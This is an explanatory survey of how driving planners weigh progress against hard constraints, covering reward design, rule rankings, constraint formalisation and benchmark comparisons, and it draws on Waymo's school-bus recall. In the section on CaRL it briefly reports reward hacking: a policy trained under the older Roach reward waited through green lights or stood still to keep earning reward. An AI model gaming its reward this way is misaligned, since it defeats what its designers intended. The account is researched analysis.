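# When progress objectives override hard constraints in learned driving planners

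## How a driving planner weighs progress against constraints

In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. According to the defect report Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), this could happen when the software judged that the car might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and no collision resulted.

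The planner is the part of a driving system that makes such a choice. It sets the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Every planner has both progress objectives and hard constraints. A progress objective is any term or rule that favours moving on, such as one for distance covered, speed, time saved or not blocking others. A hard constraint is a limit the vehicle is meant to keep however much progress it loses, such as staying stopped for that bus. Planners trained or tuned for progress sometimes break these limits, and how they do so depends largely on where in the system the limit is placed.

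### From sensors to a chosen path

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver within set conditions. The traditional design is a chain of modules, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception identifies objects and lanes in that data, such as a bus twelve metres ahead with its lights flashing. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control works the steering and brakes to follow them. Errors in one module carry through to later ones. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

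Newer end-to-end systems replace some or all of the chain with one trained model. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also describes a middle type, which keeps perception, prediction and planning as recognisable stages but trains them together. The stage names remain useful because each system still has to do all three jobs.

Many planners work by generating candidate paths and scoring them. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a clear example called PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner for nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It goes through these steps:

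1. Search the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extract their centreline.
2. Forecast every other road user for eight seconds, assuming that each keeps its present velocity.
3. Build 15 candidates from five target speeds, between 20 and 100 per cent of the speed limit, and three positions: on the centreline, a metre to its left and a metre to its right.
4. Simulate four seconds of each candidate.
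5. Score each one for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and take the highest.
6. If even the winner would collide within two seconds, brake hard instead.

The five speeds are there because a single target speed made the car either aggressive or too slow, depending on the scene. So the tension between progress and caution turns up before any learning takes place. It is visible in the formula that sets the acceleration of each candidate, the Intelligent Driver Model:

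dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s\* the safety margin, a the acceleration limit and δ a tuning exponent. The pull towards the target speed can never exceed 1, whereas the gap term grows without limit as s shrinks, so the car always brakes when it gets close enough to an obstacle that is in the formula. None of the 15 candidates has a target speed of zero, so a reason to stop affects the acceleration only if it has been translated into a gap.

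Dauner and colleagues modelled their planner's scoring step closely on nuPlan's official driving score, which is a weighted average multiplied by penalties. The average covers time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort. The penalties, which mostly cut the score to zero, cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress, such as by standing still for too long. A planner can therefore offset a little speeding with more progress, but it can't offset a collision this way. Neither the average nor the penalties cover school bus stop arms, so a planner could pass one without lowering its score unless it hit something.

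A scoring function can also choose only from the candidates it is given. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, had several planners supply 15 candidates each and ranked them all with the PDM scoring function. On a benchmark of 80 rare and difficult scenes, the rule-based candidates scored 42 out of 100, and learned generators used without them scored between 1 and 35. Adding hand-written lane changes and increasing the number of candidates to 60 raised the score to 64 with the same scoring function. The learned generators had all been trained by imitation, so the result may not apply to planners trained in other ways. But even a good scoring rule can't help if no candidate takes the right action, which may be to wait.

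### Learning from drivers and learning from rewards

A policy is a rule that maps the observed situation to an action or path. In a learned planner, it is usually a trained neural network. There are two main ways to train a policy.

Imitation learning adjusts the network until its output matches what human drivers did in recorded situations, so nobody has to write down what good driving is. Xu and colleagues recommend it only as a starting point, because the recordings are costly and include poor driving, rare events hardly appear in them, and small errors carry the car into situations that no recorded driver was in. Dauner and colleagues show this drift with a simple network of their own. It scored 86 out of 100 at forecasting the human driver's path, but between 50 and 54 when it had to drive in simulation. In one scene, it began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually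 left the road.

Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded driver with a number. At each time step t the policy receives a state s_t (positions, speeds, signals) and picks an action a_t, and the training software returns a reward R. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define the return of a trip τ as the sum of its rewards:

G(τ) = Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

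Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Knox and colleagues list what that one number should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. An outcome the designer leaves out has no influence on what the policy learns.

Many methods also discount future rewards. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and the policy acts ten times a second, a penalty ten seconds away keeps 37 per cent of its value, and one thirty seconds away keeps 5 per cent. Progress made within the next second keeps more than 90 per cent. Discounting thus favours early progress over avoiding later penalties, even if the designer weighted both correctly.

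Developers commonly combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) reports that planners trained to imitate more than 100,000 miles of urban driving handled easy scenes well, and that adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures in the hardest scenes by over 38 per cent.

According to *Mosaic* (2026), most learned planners then rely on a fixed procedure to choose or refine the final path. Engineers add this step because they have no line of code to inspect when a large network errs, its training data will never cover everything, and they can separately check any limit they can state exactly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the company's driver partly by reinforcement learning in simulation and verifying the resulting paths on board with a separate layer. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end model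 in parallel with a "classical safety stack" in a Mercedes-Benz car, though that product assists a human driver and does not replace one.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of such a mixture people wrote by hand. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve vehicles all run on models trained end to end. Even the checking layer that Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a "hard backstop" for physical limits and traffic laws is based on AI.

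### What makes a constraint hard

A soft constraint is a limit that the vehicle may break at a price, for instance to avoid something worse: crossing a lane line to spare a cyclist. The boundary with hard constraints is less clear than the words suggest. Brunke and colleagues write a limit as a quantity c that should stay at or below zero. For the school bus, c could be the car's speed while the stop arm is out. They then separate three levels of safety:

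- Hard: c ≤ 0 at every time step.
- Probabilistic: at every time step, c ≤ 0 with probability of at least p, where p is below 1.
- Soft: the designer only encourages c ≤ 0, either by charging a penalty for any excess or by keeping the expected total of c over a trip below a threshold d.

The middle level can be weaker than it looks. At ten steps a second, a thirty-second stop contains 300 steps. With p set to 0.999, the chance of at least one failure during the stop would be about 26 per cent if failures at different steps were independent. Real failures tend to cluster, which would lower the figure. The threshold d is looser still, because a policy can stay under it on average while breaking the limit badly on a few trips.

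Engineers usually enforce the constraints they call "hard" in one of four places, and the word means something different in each.

A constraint can be a penalty in a score. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) rewards a policy only for completing its route. Soft violations, such as speeding, reduce the reward by a factor, while violations treated as hard, such as collisions, end the training episode. The policy can still hit a car, but it learns that a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. That loss gets smaller as the policy nears its destination.

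Another way to impose a constraint is to limit expected cost during training. In the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) approach, a policy maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost under a set limit. The limit shapes the network during training, but nothing enforces it on the road unless engineers add a check.

A third approach is to check actions at run time. A shield, for example, checks each proposed action against a model of the surroundings and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The emergency brake in PDM-Closed is a crude form of the same idea. With such a check, more progress cannot offset a violation, but the check is only as good as its model and inputs.

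Last, a planner can discard every candidate that breaks the limit before it scores the rest. This is the strictest arrangement, but if no candidate survives, the planner needs a fallback or a way to relax the limit. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a hybrid that treats a limit as hard when some action can satisfy it and as soft, with a penalty, when none can, so the same limit can change type during a drive. The review recommends combining soft penalties in training with hard filters at run time, though it notes that the filters require accurate models and a tolerance for over-cautious behaviour.

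### Priced, outranked, unrecognised

Constraints fail in three broad ways. The labels are this reference's own and not standard terms.

A planner may treat a constraint as a penalty to trade against reward. For example, a policy might earn one point per metre and lose 20 points for crossing a solid line. If it comes up behind a slow cement mixer and could gain 30 metres by crossing the line to overtake, it will overtake, because doing so increases its reward by 10 points.

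A constraint is outranked when another goal or rule takes priority over it. For example, suppose a car is waiting at a pedestrian crossing with a tram behind it. Its rules rank "do not hold up trams" above "wait until the crossing is clear", so it sets off while a man is still walking across the far lane. Raising the penalty for entering an occupied crossing would not change this, because the planner applies the ranking before it considers any penalties.

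A constraint is unrecognised when the system misreads the situation and so never applies the limit. For example, a crossing guard in a dark coat raises a hand-held stop sign, but the perception system registers an ordinary pedestrian on the kerb. The planner drives past with a perfect score, even if its rule about stop signs is very strict.

One incident can fit several labels. Suppose the tram in the second example was standing at its stop with the doors open, and the prediction module had wrongly forecast that it would move. The ranking would still have sent the car forward, but only because of that earlier error. Correcting either fault would have kept the car where it was, so an investigator who finds one should keep looking for the other.

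### The danger of too much caution

A parked car breaks almost none of these limits, but it makes no progress. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) explains that people quickly learn they can step in front of a machine that always yields, and the machine then makes little or no progress. Training can cause the same problem. Jaeger and colleagues found that an older reward design rewarded a policy for standing still at red lights, and the policy sometimes learned to wait through the green so it could earn the reward again at the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

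A stopped vehicle can also cause harm. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects cases in which automated vehicles stopped in the wrong place, blocked lanes and obstructed first responders. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found the cars too cautious; one recalled seeing a robotaxi stay in one spot for more than 30 minutes. Other drivers cut in front of the cars, which then braked hard.

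Those interviews contain no crash figures, but the risk of a rear-end collision follows from simple mechanics. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 metres before braking. If both vehicles then brake equally hard, any smaller gap ends in a collision. A planner that brakes for every doubtful shape at the roadside repeatedly exposes the people behind it to that risk, so engineers have sound reasons to reward progress. Some of the passengers also asked which traffic rules a robotaxi should follow rigidly and which it might bend. If developers don't settle this before the car meets a case where two rules conflict, its behaviour will be whatever the weights and training data happen to produce.

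## Deciding which rules outrank which

Traffic rules conflict often enough that developers have to rank them before they set a reward or train a network. A car may be able to pass a double-parked van only by crossing a solid centre line, or may have to leave its lane to let an ambulance through. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but, as Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, makes an exception when something like the van blocks the lane.

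The law leaves other conflicts unresolved. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others in one at a time. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, point out that the traffic code makes neither rule an exception to the other.

A vehicle's behaviour implies a ranking of rules, even if nobody wrote one down. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved almost into the oncoming lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. The Waymo car's swerve implies that avoiding a collision outranks keeping to the lane, which few people would dispute. The Tesla's manoeuvre implies that passenger comfort outranks staying on the correct side of the road,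 which is much harder to defend.

### Weighted sums and strict orders

Suppose a designer gives the planner a penalty of 0.1 for each second it waits behind a van and 5 for crossing a solid line, and has it pick the option with the lowest total. Crossing then has the lower total once the expected wait passes 50 seconds. That threshold may be about right on a quiet street, but the same weights apply on a blind bend. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) identifies this dependence on the scenario and the effort of tuning as main drawbacks of weights.

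A strict order is also called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. The planner compares its options on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only to break a tie. If the rule against crossing the solid line ranks above the rule against waiting, the planner rejects crossing at the first comparison, and the car stays behind the van until the van leaves, even if that takes hours. Reversing the order is no better, because the car would then cross the line to save a single second.

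Most drivers would wait a little and then go round. To get this behaviour from a strict order, the designer has to add a rule such as "do not remain blocked for more than 50 seconds" and rank it above the solid line. But that rule would also apply to a car in a long queue, or behind a school bus, unless the designer added exceptions for those cases.

Strict orders are also oversensitive to tiny differences. Halder and colleagues describe two paths that violate the top rule by 3.005 and 3.006. The planner must take the first path, even if it violates the next rule by 100 and the second path violates it by only 2. They address this by grading violations in steps, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can count the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h can count as far worse.

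If each type of violation has a maximum grade, a weighted sum can reproduce a strict order exactly. In Halder and colleagues' example of a broken-down vehicle in the lane, a collision has one grade above zero, poor progress has six and leaving the lane has three, with weights of 32, 4 and 1. A collision adds 32 to the sum, more than the 27 added by the worst possible progress and lane-keeping together. Progress ranks above lane-keeping, so a path that passes the vehicle and soon returns to its lane has a lower total (5) than one that stays in lane but makes little progress (20).

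The planner goes wrong behind the van because the penalty for waiting has no upper limit, so a long enough wait will outweigh any fixed penalty for crossing. Adding the penalties together is not in itself the problem. If the designer capped the waiting penalty at 4, the sum would never favour crossing.

Some recent systems don't rank rules. The reward in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives each active rule +1 if the car satisfies it and −1 if the car violates it, averages these scores, and adds a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied. With five active rules, breaking any one lowers the average from 1 to 0.6. Each rule also counts for less as more rules become active.

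### Rulebooks and minimum-violation planning

The best-known scheme for ranking driving rules comes from the self-driving company nuTonomy. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function r that gives every possible outcome x a violation score r(x) of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car with good reason to speed does so only briefly.

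A rulebook is a set of such rules with a pre-order, which is a ranking that may have gaps. One rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or the rulebook can leave their order open, in which case they are incomparable. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this holds for every rule r:

if r(x) > r(y), then some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. When the ranking has no gaps or ties, this reduces to the strict order described above.

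Censi and colleagues illustrate the gaps in a rulebook's ranking with an obstacle in the lane and four possible paths. Path a stops behind the obstacle. Path b passes it within the lane but comes too close. Paths c and d cross the lane boundary and leave enough room, and d is longer than c. The rulebook puts "do not stay blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom. "Stay in lane" and "keep clear of obstacles" are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Path a is therefore the worst and c is better than d, but the rulebook does not rank b against c.

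Censi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a specification should leave open whatever its writers have no view on. But the car has to take one path, so developers add priorities until the order is complete. Ranking clearance above lane-keeping selects c, and the reverse selects b. If developers miss a gap in the order, a tie-break in the code will decide, possibly one that nobody thought about.

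Developers can extend a rulebook in three ways without changing its existing decisions: by ranking rules whose relative priority was left open, by combining equally ranked rules into one score, such as a weighted sum, or by adding a new rule below all the others. A rule added higher up can reverse those decisions.

The ranking of rules can determine whom the car hits. In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, the planner was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two oncoming vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one of them in its own lane. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions ranked equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When collisions that would be its own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices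 alone, and that regulators should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate.

NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 rules. Because these allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. The ranking can change with context. For example, progress may outrank the rules on road layout when an ambulance is on duty, so that the ambulance can drive against the traffic.

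Chang and colleagues then compared their default order with people's choices between pairs of paths in 92 scenes. The default order agreed with the majority 81 per cent of the time, close to a typical annotator's 84 per cent. Reordering the groups separately for each scene raised agreement to 86 per cent. In one scene where several pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default order favoured swerving to gain clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. No single order matches people's preferences in every scene, although part of the remaining gap comes from people disagreeing with one another.

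A rulebook ranks paths, and minimum-violation planning searches for the one that violates the rules least. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes that no vehicle can satisfy all its rules under all conditions. The usual method finds the lowest achievable violation of the top rule, holds it at that value, minimises the violation of the next rule, and continues down the list. Each round adds a constraint and takes more computing time, so Halder and colleagues wanted to express the whole ranking as one number.

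### Rankings inside a trained policy

A ranking can also guide reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate future reward separately for each of five objectives, ranked in this order: safety, risk, lane-keeping, progress and comfort. To choose an action, the software compares the options on each objective in turn, discarding every action that is clearly worse than another before moving to the next objective.

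Abouelazm and colleagues found that strictly comparing noisy estimates can make the policy remain stationary, losing a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance. They therefore treat two actions as equal when their scores differ by less than a set tolerance.

They tested the policy in the CARLA simulator at junctions without traffic lights. In the densest traffic, it completed 64 per cent of runs and collided in 35 per cent, while a policy trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives completed 43 per cent and collided in 54 per cent. Doubling the tolerance cut success to about 46 per cent and removed most of the advantage. The weighted-sum results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 18 points in success. The ranked policy's collision rate remained high even though safety came first in its ranking, because it still had to estimate which actions would lead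 to a crash.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimises expected violations, then complies as far as possible with norms overridden in a conflict with others, and only then maximises reward. Under this ordering, a car that had to cross a solid line would still prioritise crossing it as little as possible over saving time.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

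Before software can rank a rule, someone has to state it precisely. Researchers often use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Esterle and colleagues split each legal rule into a premise and a conclusion, collect its exceptions, and add them to the premise in negated form. For the solid line, the result might be:

always (solid line beside the lane AND NOT lane blocked → stay in lane)

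Some versions of the logic also measure by how much a path satisfies or breaks the rule. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, consider this useful for vague duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance.

Small changes in a rule's wording have large effects. Chang and colleagues' rule about keeping to the correct side of the road applies to the whole body of the car. When they checked only the car's centre, the preferred path changed in 69 comparisons, and a different rule decided the outcome in 171.

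Exceptions are even easier to lose. German law forbids driving so slowly as to impede traffic "without good reason". Esterle and colleagues cite an earlier formalisation that defines impeding as falling a set amount below the average speed of the surrounding vehicles. That definition is easy to compute, but it omits the exception for good reason, so it counts a car that has rightly stopped while others drive past as impeding traffic.

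### How a courtesy rule comes to outrank a duty to stop

A rule such as "do not block others" is sound by itself, but it becomes dangerous if developers let a forecast trigger it and rank it above a duty to stop.

Suppose a car is waiting behind the stop line at a red light. An ambulance is stopped behind it with its lights flashing while the crew treats a patient. The developers have ranked "clear the way for emergency vehicles" above "stay behind the stop line", which makes sense because edging forward a metre may let an ambulance through. The first rule applies when the prediction module gives at least a 50 per cent chance that the ambulance is about to move. The module gives 30 per cent, so the car stays where it is. Then another team updates the module, and it gives 60 per cent in the same scene. The car now crosses the stop line, even though the ambulance is not about to move.

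Nobody has changed either rule or the ranking, so tests that feed the planner forecasts from the old module would still pass. The strict order also magnifies the error. Under a weighted sum with penalties of 4 for blocking an ambulance and 5 for crossing the line, the expected penalty for staying would have risen from 1.2 to 2.4. Both are below 5, so the car would have stayed in both cases. Waymo's school bus recall may be a real example of this pattern, since the fault arose when the software classified the car as possibly holding up the bus.

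This weakness may not show up in experiments where the trigger is always correct. Bogdoll and colleagues trained a policy on simulated roads where an object blocks the lane. As the car approaches the object, their software cuts the weights on staying in the lane and staying on the road from 1 to 0.1. The simulator reported the obstacle, so the exception never applied by mistake. On a real road, the report would come from perception and prediction, and each false alarm would cut the penalty for leaving the lane to a tenth of its normal value.

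### Learning the limits from human drivers

Writing down 200 rules with their exceptions is slow, so some researchers infer constraints from recordings of human driving. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, fit a cost φ to each change from one state s_t to the next, on the assumption that common changes are acceptable ones:

p(s_{t+1} | s_t) ∝ exp(−φ(s_t, s_{t+1}))

The more often drivers make a move, the lower its cost. The planner treats any move with a cost above 0.05 as a violation.

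Geng and colleagues report no violations of this learned constraint on roundabout and motorway recordings not used in training. But that result only shows that the plans stayed within a limit the method itself had learned. On unseen recordings, 3 to 5 per cent of cases still broke a separate, hand-written limit on the distance to other vehicles.

A more basic weakness is that the method treats whatever drivers commonly do as expert behaviour, even when they are breaking a rule. Suppose seven in ten drivers roll through a certain stop sign. A perfect fit would give stopping a higher cost than rolling through, by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If rolling through had a cost of zero, stopping would be far over the threshold and would count as the violation.

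Recordings also don't show why a driver did something, so they give little direct evidence about which rule outranks which. Chang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using people's judgements of paths, since a person who speeds may still prefer that a robot didn't. Censi and colleagues recommend learning quantities such as the usual clearance from a parked car, and ranking hand-written safety rules above them.

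### What to write down for each rule

A usable specification states each rule, its trigger, its exceptions, its rank, and what the car should do if no option satisfies every rule. The entries below are illustrations and do not come from any company's software.

| | Solid centre line | Clearing the way |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Keep the whole vehicle on its own side | Move out of an emergency vehicle's path |
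| Trigger | A solid line borders the lane | The vehicle has its lights on and is moving towards the car; a forecast alone is not enough |
| Exceptions | A stationary object blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear; a queue or a school bus does not count as an object | People are crossing ahead, or a railway barrier is down |
| Rank | Below avoiding collisions, above saving time | Below avoiding collisions, above lane and stop lines |
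| If no option satisfies all rules | Wait, then ask a human adviser | Pull over as far as possible and stop |

Developers can easily overlook the last entry, because a ranking always produces a least bad path and the planner will follow it unless something intervenes. Halder and colleagues' planner first looks for a path that satisfies every rule, and may try to repair one that fails. Only if both attempts fail does it propose a path that deliberately breaks a rule. They recommend that a safety operator or an automated verifier approve this path before the car follows it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

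## How a progress reward puts a price on violations

A ranking shows which of two paths is better. Reinforcement learning also requires a number for how much better, because training maximises expected reward and so weighs likely gains against unlikely losses. When a designer combines a reward for progress with a finite penalty for violations, dividing the penalty by the reward per metre gives how many metres of progress offset one violation.

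Knox and colleagues closely examined ten published rewards and describe one that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used in 2019 to train a simulated car on a roundabout. At 5 m/s the car earned about 5 points every tenth of a second, and it lost 10 points for a collision, so two tenths of a second of driving offset a collision. Min, Kim and Huh (2019) gave half a point for overtaking a vehicle and subtracted a quarter of a point for changing lane and 10 points for a collision. Forty overtakes with one lane change each therefore offset a collision. Wang and colleagues (2020) subtracted 50 points for a collision and the same amount for running out of time.

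In all three designs a crash also ended the episode, so the car lost the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. On the roundabout, a car that crashed halfway lost about 610 points this way, some sixty times the crash penalty itself. This loss provides most of a policy's incentive to avoid crashing, but its size depends on how much of the route is left, not on whom the car hits.

Putting a finite price on violations is not necessarily a mistake. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If an hour of a passenger's time were worth $20, a reward based on these values would weigh one death equally with 580,000 hours saved. Few dangerous shortcuts save that much time per expected death. The published rewards set far lower prices, and nobody chose those prices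 deliberately. All eight teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove well enough.

Some rules are also hard to express as a penalty that can be traded off against progress. For example, the law forbids a driver to pass a stopped school bus, however much time it would save.

### Comparing a drive with staying parked

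Knox and colleagues devised a test for prices that are too low, and it requires no training. It compares the returns of three trips: one that ends in a crash halfway, one in which the car never leaves its parking space, and one that reaches the destination. Almost anyone would put them in that order, from worst to best. If the reward does too, there must be some probability of success p at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked:

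G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

In the worked example, the returns are −5 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −10 for a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the probability of success is p = 5/20 = 0.25. Under this reward, a car that crashes three times for every successful trip is as good as a parked one, and driving is better than staying parked if the car succeeds any more often than that. If the route is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway along it on average, the break-even point is one collision every 0.83 km.

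For a realistic standard, such as one crash in 10,000 trips, the designer would have to lower the return of a crash from −10 to about −150,000 to make staying parked as good as driving at that crash rate.

The survey covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. Knox and colleagues examined ten rewards closely, and for nine of them they could compare the return from crashing halfway with the return from staying parked. Crashing halfway had the higher return in seven of the nine, so a planner maximising one of those rewards would choose setting off over staying parked even if a crash was certain.

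The other two rewards ranked the outcomes correctly but set a low standard for safety. Isele and colleagues (2018) used a reward for crossing an intersection that gave −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time ran out and 0.8 for success. Crossing and waiting therefore break even at p = 0.83, or about five successful crossings per crash. The strictest reward, from Cai and colleagues (2019), broke even at one collision per kilometre.

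For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying the age group's normal rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed 2,000 times as many crashes.

These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds and left out discounting. One of the seven rewards that favoured a crash came from a racing video game. The test also measures the reward, not the trained policy. A policy that can drive safely earns more by doing so, even if a much worse driver would still have earned an acceptable reward. A low penalty relative to the progress reward matters most when safe progress is temporarily impossible and the car must either wait or take a risk, such as behind a stopped school bus.

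Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded particular behaviour as well as outcomes, which is called reward shaping. For example, they gave points for overtaking or subtracted points for leaving the centre of the lane. In one, the car lost points for delaying its entry into an intersection when it had right of way at a stop sign. Reward shaping speeds up learning, but each added reward or penalty is another term to trade off against the rest, and the behaviour it encourages may be wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

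### The case for mild penalties

A practical reason to keep penalties mild is that an untrained policy crashes constantly. If every crash subtracts 150,000 points, the policy may quickly learn never to move, and then it gathers no experience from which to learn to drive better.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that it doesn't justify a permanently low penalty. Developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They can also set the true penalty at a level suited to real roads, but begin training with a much smaller one and raise it to the true value as the policy improves. The largest penalty weight that doesn't make the policy freeze depends on how well the policy drives, so a weight that works early in training will be too low once the policy drives competently. Some constrained training methods adjust such a weight automatically.

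Another option is to leave progress out of the reward. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the planner in *Imitation Is Not Enough* received penalties only for collisions and for leaving the road. Standing still would have been the best policy in traffic that reacts to the car, but the planner learned to drive because its developers also trained it to imitate people, and because the other vehicles in its simulator replayed recorded movements and would run into a stationary car. This approach avoided having to choose a reward per metre, but the planner then learned to move forward largely by copying the recorded drivers, including their bad habits.

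### CaRL's single reward

Jaeger and colleagues' own design, CaRL, takes the opposite course and rewards only route completion. At each time step, the reward is:

r_t = RC_t · Π p_t − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route the car covers in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each p_t is a factor between 0 and 1 for one type of soft violation. The factor for driving in the opposing lane is 0 while the car is in that lane, so the car gets no reward for those metres. The factor for speeding falls steadily to 0 at 8 km/h above the limit. If a simple forecast shows a collision within the next second, the car gets half the usual reward for 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

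Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The terminal penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest.

A route yields at most 100 points, so the policy can't collect reward indefinitely. It could under Roach, the older design, which gave points at every step for matching a target speed, including a target of zero at a red light. This led some policies to wait through green lights. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by doing something the designer did not want.

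The two rewards also responded differently to larger mini-batches. A mini-batch is the set of recorded steps that the software averages over each time it adjusts the network, and large ones allow many simulators to run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues measured the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. When they raised the mini-batch from 256 steps to 1,024, the score fell from 34 to 2 with Roach's reward and rose from 21 to 38 with CaRL's.

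With Roach's reward and large batches, the car stayed still on many routes because it could earn points just for being in a good position and facing the right way. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise help training escape this behavior. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the drop from 34 to 2 is much larger than the variation between runs. At the smaller batch size, however, Roach's reward did better than CaRL's, so CaRL's design is an improvement only with enough computing power.

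### CaRL beside hand-written planners

Jaeger and colleagues then scaled CaRL's training to 300 million steps in the CARLA simulator and 500 million in nuPlan. They compared it with rule-based planners and planners trained by imitation. In nuPlan, the other vehicles either replay recorded movements or react to the car.

| Planner | Type | CARLA | nuPlan, replayed traffic | nuPlan, reacting traffic |
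|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Lite | Rules | 73 | – | – |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | – | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| PlanT | Imitation | 62 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | – | 89.6 | 82.7 |

The rule-based planners did better in both simulators, though PDM-Lite had an advantage because it received advance information from the simulator about which hazard was coming and had special rules for some hazards. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4, which may have helped it avoid collisions.

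Jaeger and colleagues also replaced some of CaRL's factors with a weighted sum that copied nuPlan's scoring formula, and doubled the training to a billion steps. This version scored 93.9 and 93.1, above PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. They still advise against such a reward in general, because in CARLA it brought back the problem of the car not driving. The reward worked in nuPlan partly because each scene starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed.

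Later comparisons place CaRL close to the best planners, with no clear winner. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) gives it a driving score of 74.4 on CARLA's maps, against 75.1 for the newer PlanT 2.0 and 72.0 for PDM-Lite. *PlanRL* (2026) reports better results than CaRL's released model, but that model was trained with a different simulated car and CARLA version.

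On nuPlan, *CarPLAN* (2026) scores 91.4 in replayed traffic, level with CaRL, but 84.6 in reactive traffic. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports 90.0 in replayed traffic for a textbook method that generates a grid of possible paths and picks the best.

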